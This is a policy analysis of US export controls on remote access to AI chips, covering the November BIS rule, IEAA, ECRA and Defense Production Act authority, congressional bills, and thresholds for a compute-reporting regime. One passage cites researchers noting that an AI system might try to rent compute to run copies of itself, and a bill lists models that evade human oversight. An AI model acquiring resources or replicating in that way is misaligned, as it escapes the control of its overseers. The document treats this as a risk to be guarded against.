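The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and which was never enforced. The rule would have sorted countries into three tiers: close allies could import advanced chips fairly freely, Macau and the D:5 countries were barred from importing them, and everyone else had a quota. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* gives the basic quota as 790 million TPP per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which a country could double by making commitments to the US government. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also added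 a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models and expanded a scheme for approving data centres in advance.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. Exporters could not be sure which parts still applied, particularly where the text repeated older requirements. The November rule removes the control on model weights and the quotas, so no country now has a ceiling on the compute it can accumulate. BIS instead examines individual shipments and the customers of individual data centres.

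### Why American data centres fall outside the rule

All the new licence requirements apply to an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. Delivering an Nvidia chip to a data centre in Virginia is none of these, and the chip stays in Virginia when an engineer in Beijing logs in. BIS could have tried to treat the login itself as an export, but it is disputed whether its statute would allow that, and the bureau's own advisory opinions suggest that a login is not an export. Wiley reads the November rule as narrowing the old position on cloud services without overturning it.

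The Singapore company's order illustrates this, assuming its Chinese parent is also its ultimate parent. Each of the four providers would supply 8,000 H100-equivalents, or about 127 million TPP, more than ten times the threshold.

The Japanese data centre needs a licence to serve the company, whether the operator is Japanese or American. This reaches further than the customer-identification proposal would have. The Malaysian data centre needs the same licence, and new chips for it also fall under the five-country requirement unless the operator is American. The two data centres in the United States need no export licence, even though they would supply half of the order.

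If both foreign operators applied, BIS would see 16,000 H100-equivalents going to one corporate group and could ask what they were for. It would have no routine way to learn about the other 16,000. The company could avoid the new rule by moving the whole order to the United States, if American providers had the capacity and were willing. Splitting the order into pieces below the threshold would be much harder, because it would take at least 43 unlinked data centres. That arrangement might be adequate for running finished models, but training a single large model across it would be very slow.

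If the two foreign providers had started the 90-day rental on 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, the company would have finished just before the licence deadline.

Deals of this size were common before November. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, which is more than 40 times the threshold. Tencent's deal with Nscale in Indonesia is about 20 times the threshold. Because Nscale is not American, any chips it has yet to ship there would also fall under the five-country requirement.

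### How much compute Chinese companies use remotely

Data centres in the United States provide about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips, according to the best available estimate. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarises the source, a December 2026 report on China's access to compute by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group. ByteDance accounts for most of this access. The report estimates that by the end of 2026 the company will be renting the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American providers, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

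At Epoch AI's conversion rate for the GB200, 60,000 Blackwells are about 150,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of about 25,000 to 500,000. If ByteDance makes up most of the 13 per cent, Chinese companies would be renting at least 1.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide. That total is at least as uncertain as the ByteDance figure, so it gives little more than the order of magnitude.

Some of the American chips ByteDance rents may not be used to train Chinese models. The company still owns 19.9 per cent of TikTok's US business, and Rogelberg notes that part of the rented capacity may serve that business.

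IAPS took its estimate of a 60 per cent addition to China's compute from a post on The Substrate, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. The post's main conclusion is that nobody knows the real amount. It estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents of the compute that American labs do not rent. The 60 per cent comes from the lower figure, which is likelier, according to the post, if press reports are accurate.

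The same post cites a ChinaTalk simulation that estimated about 1 million H100-equivalents, an increase of at least 80 per cent. These percentages depend heavily on how much compute China is assumed to have already. Another ChinaTalk analysis inferred from demand for AI services that China's total was about 2.8 million. If that total includes rented chips, 670,000 would be just under a quarter of it and add about 30 per cent to the rest.

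It seems plausible that roughly a million H100-equivalents are rented, mostly outside the United States. If so, the November rule covers most of these rentals. The share it leaves out is small, but could grow if the rule makes the covered rentals harder to get.

### Disputes over the rule

John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as an important step against loopholes that China had used for years. Industry lawyers have been more critical, particularly about what the rule means for past business.

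The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes several assertions about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before November, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". Wiley's history supports this criticism. In 2014, BIS reaffirmed its 2009 opinion that the export rules did not cover cloud services. Wiley concludes that, before the new rule, US export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips could not be sent without a licence. In the rule, BIS defends the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", because Chinese-owned companies already needed a licence to receive the chips. This is a good reason to change the policy, but a weaker reason to think that companies which relied on the published advice had broken the old one.

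The way the government made the rule has also attracted criticism. According to Johnson, the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment before issuing the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Advance notice would have given Chinese customers time to sign contracts and take delivery, which is a fair argument for speed. But industry comments would probably have brought out the unclear points about linked sites and multiple customers.

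A data centre will have to keep checking its tenants for as long as it serves them, whereas an exporter can check a shipment once. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes limits on remote access as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use compute over time. The burden of checking seems manageable for the largest rentals, since providers already record capacity for billing and negotiate these contracts individually. It will be heavier for a big cloud company with many small Chinese customers if BIS decides to count those customers together.

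Enforcement abroad is uncertain. BIS has few direct ways to compel a foreign data centre that has already bought its chips, so it relies mainly on threatening to cut off future supplies. It can put a company on the Entity List, which makes a licence necessary for most American technology. It also warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) recounts reports that the Commerce Department stalled for months over listing Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. The department listed it on 23 November, along with six other Southeast Asian companies. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft report, expects smugglers to respond to the five-country requirement by moving to Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

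The economic objection to tighter controls is that they reduce revenue and push China to make its own chips faster. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that remote access was "a feature of the last policy", but conceded that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them. If he is right about the second point, strict controls on sales are hard to defend while rental is unrestricted.

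Rhodium Group has estimated the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese companies under different policies. In one scenario, Washington enforces the remote-access controls, stops smuggling and withdraws licences for the H200, an older Nvidia chip that it now allows into China. This raises the American lead in 2027 from 6 to 1 to 12 to 1. By 2030 the lead could be 17 to 1 if Chinese chipmaking expands slowly, but only 5 to 1 if it expands quickly. Because the scenario combines three policies, these estimates don't isolate the effect of the November rule.

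In Rhodium's other scenario, Washington makes a deal that channels Chinese rentals through the big American cloud companies. The lead peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls to between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 by 2030. In return, the US government could monitor the rentals more easily than if they went through foreign providers. According to the Carnegie Endowment, this easier monitoring is probably why Chinese companies have preferred to rent in third countries. It is also the best argument for leaving American data centres outside the licence requirement, but it holds only if the government is actually monitoring them, and the November rule does not require them to report what their Chinese customers rent.

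## What legal authority would a new category rest on?

A compute-access regime would need the power to make cloud providers record and report what their largest customers rent, whether the chips are in the United States or abroad. Three existing statutes could supply part of that power: the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and the Defense Production Act. Congress could also pass a new law, and a defence bill released on 8 December 2026 brings it closer to legislating on remote access.

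### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

Congress passed IEEPA in 1977. Before using it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, if the property or the person handling it is under US jurisdiction. The Act also lets the president require anyone to keep full records of those transactions and hand over complete information about them, under oath if necessary.

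IEEPA's power over records is close to what a compute-access regime needs. When an American provider rents 8,000 chips to a company in Singapore, the government could require the provider to report chip-hours as easily as customer names. BIS did not ask for a running count of each customer's chips in its 2024 proposal, but nothing in IEEPA prevented it from doing so. The president would probably have to issue a new order first, because Trump's 2021 order is about identity checks.

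IEEPA is much weaker when the customer is American. An American subsidiary of a Chinese company still involves a foreign interest, so the Singapore company's parent could not avoid the Act by renting through a Delaware company. But a start-up with only American owners is outside the Act. The government would also struggle to use IEEPA to collect reports on OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the world's largest tenants. It could argue that foreign shareholders, such as the Japanese investor SoftBank in OpenAI's case, give their contracts a foreign interest, but by that reasoning so would the shareholders of almost every large American company. This gap hardly matters for a regime meant only to track foreign access, but it rules out IEEPA as the sole basis for one meant to track large training runs by anyone.

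IEEPA also has limits abroad. A Malaysian company that rents its own chips to a Singaporean customer is not a U.S. person, and the transaction may involve no American party. The U.S. government can threaten the company with sanctions, but it has no simple way under IEEPA to make the company file monthly reports.

Congress has exempted some transactions from IEEPA, including personal communications and the exchange of "informational materials" such as films and publications. In 2020, the Commerce Department tried to use IEEPA to ban the video app TikTok, partly by forbidding American companies to host its service. Federal judges blocked the ban, largely because of these exemptions. A customer who uses rented chips to serve a chatbot or generate videos might also invoke them. That argument would be weaker against a duty to report chip-hours, because reporting doesn't stop anyone from communicating.

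An IEEPA regime lasts as long as presidents want it to. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and the president can end it sooner. Congress can also end it by resolution, but the president can veto the resolution. In practice, emergencies last a long time. Presidents of both parties have renewed the 2015 cyber emergency, and IEEPA sustained the US export-control system from 2001 to 2018 after the previous export statute lapsed.

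The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in February 2026, when it held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had argued that the power to "regulate" imports included the power to tax them. Three justices in the majority relied partly on the "major questions" doctrine, under which Congress must speak clearly before the executive can claim a power of great economic and political importance. The other three thought that an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to reach that result.

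The *Learning Resources* ruling probably does little harm to identity checks or usage reports, because IEEPA expressly covers records and information. It would matter more for funding, because a levy on each chip-hour to pay for a supervisor would look much like a tax, and the government could not now safely base one on IEEPA. A rule requiring government approval for every large foreign rental would be easier to defend, since IEEPA allows the president to prohibit transactions, but providers could still invoke the major questions doctrine against it.

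### Why export law does not clearly cover a login

ECRA, the statute behind the November rule, gives the Commerce Department lasting power to control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, even without a declared emergency. An export is the shipment or transmission of an item (a commodity, software or technology) out of the United States. When a customer abroad logs in remotely to a computer in the United States, only the results of the computation leave the country.

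The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has addressed this problem in three advisory opinions, which are written answers to companies' questions. The first, in January 2009, concerned businesses that sold computing capacity over a network. BIS concluded that supplying capacity was not in itself subject to the export rules, because the customer received the use of a machine, not an item. It added that a provider who sent the customer controlled software or technology still had to follow the rules. If the customer moved controlled data through the provider's machines, the customer, not the provider, was the exporter.

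The second opinion, in January 2011, dealt with a provider's staff. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, which is called a "deemed export". A provider asked whether it needed licences for the foreign administrators who maintained its servers, since customers might keep controlled data there. BIS decided that it did not, since the provider was not the exporter of its customers' data. In November 2014, BIS applied similar reasoning to software that customers use online without downloading it, and concluded that a customer who never receives a copy of the program has not received an export.

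BIS wrote all three opinions before today's AI chips existed and without large training runs in mind. It can abandon an advisory opinion, but it cannot change the statute. When Congress passed ECRA in 2018, it used the familiar terms and did not mention remote access. IAPS therefore wants Congress to settle the question.

Under the November rule, BIS does not have to show that a login is an export, because the rule, as Morrison Foerster describes it, is an end-use control on the data centre's chips. BIS could use the same method to impose reporting duties on foreign data centres. For example, it could license a data centre in Osaka on condition that it reports each large tenant's chip-hours.

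ECRA covers some services directly. BIS can control what U.S. persons do anywhere to support nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, or foreign military, security and intelligence services, even if no item is exported. An American provider can therefore break the law by knowingly renting chips to a Chinese military intelligence unit. But this power depends on the customer's identity or purpose, which the provider may not know, so it would be a poor basis for collecting reports on thousands of ordinary jobs.

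A more promising use of ECRA is to exchange an exemption for information. Under the November rule, companies with American headquarters can receive chips in five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill that Jim Banks, Elizabeth Warren and four other senators introduced in April, would extend this approach. A "trusted United States person" could install advanced chips abroad, outside the arms-embargoed countries, without the usual licences. In return, the company would have to:

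- set security standards, including for remote access
- keep at least half of its computing capacity in the United States
- have no more than 10 per cent of its beneficial ownership in countries of concern
- follow "robust know-your-customer standards"
- undergo an annual audit or attest that it complies

The know-your-customer clause isn't limited to foreign customers or foreign sites. BIS could apparently require a trusted company to keep records on its American tenants too, which it could hardly order under ECRA alone. But companies can decline such a bargain, and a provider with all its chips in Texas would gain nothing from an export exemption.

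### The letter to Anthropic

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by letter, as it did for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The rules allow this when BIS sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a particular kind of user, such as a foreign military intelligence service. In August 2022, BIS restricted Nvidia's best AI chips by letter, about six weeks before it published general rules on them.

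According to IAPS, the letter to Anthropic did not create an export classification for the models. A classification would have contained technical limits that would let other developers tell whether their own models were covered. The only classification BIS had created for model weights came from the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. The letter also did not specify which part of the service was controlled. It applied to any way of sending or taking a model out of the country, which follows ECRA's definition of an export.

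Anthropic responded by cutting off access at the application level, so it presumably read the letter as covering people who only sent questions to a model. That reading is hard to reconcile with the 2014 advisory opinion. If a customer can use software in an American data centre without receiving an export, the same should be true of a customer who uses a model there, since the weights stay there.

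The letter is also broader than the reason given for it. Rules on military intelligence users let BIS keep a product from a narrow group, but the letter required a licence for foreign nationals worldwide. BIS could send a similar letter ordering a cloud company to stop renting chips to anyone abroad until it obtained a licence. The company would probably comply even if its lawyers doubted that the letter was lawful, because it depends on BIS for its other exports.

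For a compute-access regime, letters are useful mainly in an emergency. BIS can send one in days, which could matter if it learned of a dangerous training run. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, and the company's rivals may never see the text. Providers need to know in advance which rentals to measure and what to report, so the duties have to be in a published rule.

### Reporting under the Defense Production Act

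The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct industrial production for national defence. It also lets the government demand information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can meet defence needs. BIS already uses this power to run compulsory surveys of particular industries, such as chipmaking.

President Biden relied on the Act in October 2023 to collect reports from AI developers. Executive Order 14110 required companies training the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of safety tests. A less noticed provision required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. This provision covered compute providers directly, whether their customers were American or foreign.

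In September 2024, BIS proposed to make the reports quarterly. The proposal covered training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. BIS had not finalised it when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The underlying Act did not change, so a president could bring the reports back.

Biden's cluster reports would have shown how much capacity a company had, but not who was renting it. The Act's power to collect information looks broad enough to cover those customers too, if the government can explain why the answers matter to national defence. The easiest first step would be for BIS to survey the dozen or so largest providers, asking how much compute each of their biggest customers had rented in the past year and where the customer's ultimate parent was based. No court ruled on whether Biden's use of the Act was lawful, but a survey of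 who uses the country's AI chips would be closer to the usual industrial studies than a demand for safety-test results.

The power to collect information does not let the government make providers turn customers away. The Act also lets the president set priorities among contracts and allocate scarce materials and services, and in theory a government could use those powers to move compute from one customer to another. But they exist to secure supplies for defence, and would be an awkward basis for identity checks or for refusing suspicious orders.

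The penalties are also light. A company that wilfully ignores a request for information faces a fine of up to $10,000, and its staff could face up to a year in prison. The possible prison term may deter people, but the fine is trivial compared with the Singapore company's four orders, each worth $35 million. Most of the Act, including the information power, will also expire unless Congress renews it, and any reporting system based on that power would then lapse. Congress has renewed the Act dozens of times since 1950, usually without much controversy.

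Foreign data centres are largely beyond the US government's legal reach. It could ask an American company about its sites in Japan, but could not easily compel a Japanese company to answer a survey about American industry.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress have been trying since 2024 to bring cloud access under export law. The House passed an early version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the current House bill, H.R. 2683, in 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0.

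Lawler brought the bill to the floor on 12 January 2026 under a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. It passed by 369 votes to 22. Nobody spoke against the bill in the debate, which is recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, summed up the case for it: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, supported the bill but attacked Trump for abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it.

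The bill would add remote access by foreign persons to the activities the Commerce Department can regulate under ECRA. It would make similar changes throughout the statute, so the department could require licences for remote access and investigate and punish violations, as it does for exports. Because the chips would not have to move, the new power would extend to data centres in the United States. BIS could then require licences for all four of the Singapore company's orders, not only the two in Malaysia and Japan.

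The bill alone would not require providers to do anything. The Commerce Department would first have to write a rule, and keep two congressional committees informed of the national security risk, how the rule would address it and what it might cost the economy. The committees could not veto the rule. The House definition of remote access also requires the Secretary of Commerce to find that use of the item could pose a serious risk. This could become a problem for a reporting system, because most large rentals are harmless and part of the purpose of reports is to find out which ones are not. The Secretary might have to make a finding about a whole class of chips before BIS could ask for reports on everyone who rents them.

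Neither the House bill nor its Senate counterpart, S. 3519, covers American customers. The Senate bill also covers a narrower range of countries and services than the House bill. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican and a co-sponsor, told the House that remote access meant access by persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. That describes the Senate bill, but the text before the House applied to any foreign person.

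Supporters of the bill have described it both as creating a new power and as clarifying existing law. Lawler told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Representative John Moolenaar, in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill to stop Chinese companies from accessing export-controlled American*, argued that the bill "makes it clear" that export law covers cloud compute. BIS lacks the power until the bill passes if Lawler is right, but may have had it all along if the bill only clarifies the law. The advisory opinions support Lawler's account.

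Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed a more direct measure in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole*. Their bill would require American cloud platforms to verify their users' identities. They presented it as a way to help companies flag suspicious behaviour and report misuse. The bill would give KYC rules a statutory basis that did not depend on a declared emergency, but a compute-access regime would still need a duty to measure usage.

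### The defence bill of December 2026

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act nearly every year, so members often attach other bills to it. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) calls the act one of the few "must-pass" bills and counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 version. Many of those were about getting the military to adopt AI faster. Members are now using the fiscal 2027 bill to try to pass controls on AI chips.

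In June 2026, Lawler offered his House text as an amendment to the defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). He added a requirement for a yearly report on how China's military uses AI, including how its Cyberspace Force exploits access to American and allied chips. A July news report on the website of the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) listed three chip bills in the Senate's main package of amendments: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act on tracking chips abroad. The list did not include the Remote Access Security Act.

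Remote access nevertheless became more prominent in the Senate package. The April version of the AI OVERWATCH Act mentioned it only in the security standards for trusted companies. By 14 July, the bill would require the Commerce Department to certify to Congress, before licensing exports of less advanced AI chips, that those exports would not "facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties", according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

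The text released on 8 December apparently goes further. Chris McGuire, who worked on President Biden's National Security Council, said the bill would oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips and would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The ban matches the AI OVERWATCH Act, so the licence requirement may come from a revised version of that bill and not from Lawler's.

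On 8 December, the provision was not yet law. Shepardson and Freifeld expected that the House might vote within the week, after which the Senate would have to pass the bill and the president sign it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes divisions on water projects and forests. Because the bill covers so much, opponents of a single chip provision would find it hard to vote the whole bill down, but an unrelated dispute could delay everything. In July, Democrats voted against opening debate on the Senate's version because of the Iran war and the bill's cost.

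McGuire's description leaves open whether Congress would direct BIS to require a licence under its existing powers or amend ECRA to make remote access itself something BIS can control, as Lawler proposed. If Congress relied on existing powers, the November rule might already meet most of the requirement, and American data centres could remain exempt. Only such an amendment would clearly cover a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia. Either approach would strengthen the November rule in court, since a judge would have difficulty finding that BIS lacked the power to do what Congress had ordered.

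A licence requirement is stricter than a compute-access regime, but BIS could use licensing to build such a regime. It often creates "licence exceptions", which let companies that meet certain conditions proceed without applying. For instance, BIS could require a licence for every large rental to a foreign customer, then exempt providers that verify the customer's ultimate parent and report monthly chip-hours. Only the riskiest rentals would need individual approval. BIS has not proposed such an exception, though the shipping reports in the November rule follow the same logic.

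### How the courts would treat a regime made by rule

A regime that rests only on agency rules is exposed to lawsuits. Until 2024, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, requiring judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still give weight to an agency's view, especially one the agency has held consistently for a long time.

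*Loper Bright* would make it risky for BIS to announce that logging in to a cloud service counts as an export. BIS has consistently said in advisory opinions since 2009 that cloud service falls outside its rules, and a challenger would quote them. The challenger might also quote Lawler and Amo, who told the House in January that current law did not cover remote access or did not do so explicitly. Courts usually give little weight to what members of a later Congress think an earlier law means, so the advisory opinions would be the more serious obstacle.

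However, Congress has made such a case hard to bring. ECRA exempts the bureau's work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which companies normally challenge federal rules. This exemption allowed BIS to issue the November rule without advance comment. A company would probably have to argue that BIS had violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers. In 2025, the Supreme Court said that claims of the second kind rarely succeed. The company could also wait until BIS tried to punish it and then contest the rule as a defence, but few businesses would want to risk the penalties.

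Rules based on IEEPA and the Defense Production Act have less protection from lawsuits. The judges who blocked the TikTok ban reviewed the Commerce Department's decisions in the ordinary way, and courts would review a customer-identification rule the same way. An information request under the Defense Production Act would be open to challenge if it had only a weak connection to national defence. These two statutes give the government its clearest power to demand records, but they also expose it to closer court review. The statute that best protects it from lawsuits is the one that least clearly covers a cloud rental.

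A new category may be more at risk from a change of president than from lawsuits. Biden's successor revoked the order behind his AI reporting requirement and declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, though no court had struck down either. Providers would have little reason to invest in systems for measuring and reporting usage if they expected the next president to drop the requirement. A new statute would be harder to undo. It could also cover both American and foreign customers, set penalties to match the size of the rentals, and fund a supervisor, though the Constitution would limit inspections.

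The executive branch can issue a rule first, and Congress can write it into statute later. In January 2025 the Commerce Department used its IEEPA powers to keep most Chinese cars out of the United States, citing the risk that drivers' data would reach China. The December defence bill would write that ban into law until at least 2042. A compute-access regime could develop in the same way, starting with reports on foreign tenants under IEEPA and conditions on foreign data centres under ECRA. These measures would cover the rentals that most worry US policymakers. Covering the large American tenants as well would require the Defense Production Act or a new statute, and only a new statute could impose the full set of duties on their providers.

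| Route | Whom it can bind | What it can demand | Does it reach domestic customers? | How durable it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | American providers and their foreign branches, when a foreign person has an interest in the rental | Identity checks, records, usage reports, refusal of service | No, unless they have a foreign owner or other foreign interest | Needs an emergency that the president renews every year |
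| ECRA | Exporters and foreign data centres using controlled chips; American providers only for certain military, intelligence and weapons-related support | Licences, with reports and audits as conditions | No, except through conditions that a provider accepts in return for an exemption | Permanent statute, but BIS can change the rules |
| Defense Production Act | Companies in the United States | Information relevant to national defence, but probably not identity checks or refusal of service | Yes, for reporting | Expires unless Congress renews it |
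| New statute | Whomever Congress names, though enforcement abroad would still depend on chip exports or other governments | Any of these duties, within constitutional limits | Yes, if Congress chooses; the Remote Access Security Act would not | Lasts until Congress repeals it or a deadline in the law passes |

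## Which customers, services and amounts of compute should it cover?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes deciding which companies must meet which obligations as the main problem in designing regulation. For a compute-access regime, that means deciding which customers and layers of cloud service to cover, and how much compute triggers the duties. All three choices depend on the regime's purpose.

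### Keeping compute from rivals or watching for dangerous AI

A government might want to deny compute to particular foreign states. The Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, said when it announced its November rule that it aimed to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The relevant customers are then companies from the restricted countries and their subsidiaries elsewhere. An American start-up with American owners is not relevant to this aim, however much compute it rents.

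A government might instead want to know who is developing dangerous AI. A model that helps people make biological weapons is dangerous whether a domestic or a foreign company trained it. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers also record and check domestic customers who use compute on the scale needed for the most advanced models. Egan and Heim mention that a customer could also be an AI system trying to obtain compute for itself, perhaps to run copies of itself. They want providers to make sure that a legitimate legal entity is behind every such account, which only works if the checks include domestic accounts.

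International agreements on catastrophic risk need still wider coverage. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. That principle applies regardless of the owner's nationality or whether the user rents or owns the chips.

American lawmakers have mixed the two purposes. The Senate's Remote Access Security Act, S. 3519, lists the risks that would justify controls, including AI models that make weapons of mass destruction easier to build and models that evade human oversight. Developers of any nationality could create those risks, but the bill covers only customers linked to four countries.

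A regime could serve both purposes with one system of measurement and different thresholds. Providers already bill American customers by the chip-hour, so counting these customers' usage would add little work. The objections to including them are mostly about law and privacy. Existing export and emergency powers give the government little authority over domestic customers, and many companies would object to telling the government about lawful research. It seems reasonable to cover American customers only when they rent very large amounts of compute.

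### How the House and Senate define remote access

The House and Senate versions of the Remote Access Security Act show how much depends on a definition. Senators Dave McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons introduced the Senate version in December 2025. The House passed its version in January 2026, and the text is in the Congressional Record.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
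| Customer | Any foreign person | Governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, people under their jurisdiction, and companies located or headquartered there or with an ultimate parent there |
| Item | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
| Service | Any network connection, including the internet or a cloud service | Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) only |
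| Where the customer logs in | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Required finding | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | Use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Duration | No end date | Ten years |

Neither bill sets a compute threshold, so renting one listed chip for an hour could count as remote access under either definition. The Commerce Department would have to set any threshold by rule.

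The Senate bill's parent-company test would cover the Singapore company as a "foreign person of concern" because its ultimate parent is in China. The House bill would cover it as a foreign company. If the company rented through a Delaware subsidiary, the Senate bill might work better. Export law does not normally treat a company incorporated in the United States as foreign, so the House bill might apply only through the subsidiary's foreign staff.

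The Senate bill's location test creates a different gap. If the Singapore company sent its engineers to an office in California, their access to chips in Virginia would no longer fit the definition. It is also unclear whether an engineer in Kuala Lumpur who logs in to a data centre elsewhere in Malaysia is "where the item is physically located". A compute-access regime could avoid these problems by basing coverage on who controls the customer, regardless of where its staff work.

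The Senate's requirement that use of an item "has demonstrated" a serious risk could also delay controls. The Secretary of Commerce might satisfy it by pointing to past misuse of similar chips, but a strict reading would allow controls only after some harm had occurred, which would make the requirement a poor basis for collecting early warnings.

### Why include managed platforms but not all software?

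Senator McCormick's office (2025) describes the services in the Senate bill as infrastructure "such as servers, processors and storage". IAPS considers this too narrow because a customer can train the same model on a managed platform (PaaS). It recommends adding PaaS to the definition, including any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate an artificial intelligence model".

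Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, a law firm's summary, reads the House bill as covering finished software (SaaS) as well as IaaS. IAPS agrees that the House text appears to cover SaaS, and warns that this could give the government sweeping power over ordinary software services. Covering SaaS would also let BIS control who may use American AI models. IAPS does not rule that out, but argues that if Congress wants BIS to have this power, it should set clear limits, so that the executive branch relies less on laws that fit AI models badly.

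For a compute-access regime, the case for leaving out SaaS is stronger. A company that sells a chatbot usually rents chips to run it, and its cloud provider already counts those chips. Counting each user's questions would record the same compute twice and bring in millions of people who rent no chips. The regime would miss a foreign customer that gets what it wants by sending huge numbers of questions to someone else's model, but controlling access to models is a separate policy.

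The category would still need a clearer boundary between platforms and software. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a finished model with their own data, and the IAPS wording covers fine-tuning. A practical test would be whether the customer decides what computation the chips perform. Heim and colleagues use a similar test, which covers services flexible enough for customers to define their own use.

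IAPS would apply the law to everything on the Commerce Control List, which also includes some chip-design software. A regime only for AI compute could cover just the advanced AI chips, the narrowest option IAPS considers.

### FLOP, chips, chip-hours or dollars

A threshold has to use something providers can measure, which is rarely what worries the government. The table applies four possible measures to the Singapore company, which rents 8,000 H100-equivalents from each of four providers for 90 days.

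| Measure | Each order | All four orders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP | About 2.5 × 10²⁵ | About 10²⁶ | The provider has to guess how the customer used the chips |
| Chips held at once | 8,000 | 32,000 | Takes no account of time |
| Chip-hours over a period | 17.3 million | 69.1 million | Builds up slowly unless the provider counts the hours in the contract |
| Spending at $2 a chip-hour | $35 million | $138 million | Prices change, and companies pay no rent on their own chips |

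The FLOP figures come from multiplying chips by time, speed and utilisation, the share of the rated speed that the customer actually achieves. For one order:

8,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for each provider, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order, would therefore miss all four orders. The company could use about 10²⁶ FLOP in total while buying only a quarter of that from each provider.

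The calculation uses an H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, which is about half its 8-bit speed. The same order can fall above or below the threshold depending on the number format and utilisation, neither of which appears on the bill.

A customer's total FLOP is also a poor measure of the compute used to train any one model. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as the training run, because developers experiment and start again. A customer that has used 10²⁶ FLOP may have trained a model with only 2.5 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

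Counting the chips a customer holds at once is much simpler, and the provider knows the number when it signs the contract. The November export rule works this way, so it doesn't account for how long a rental lasts.

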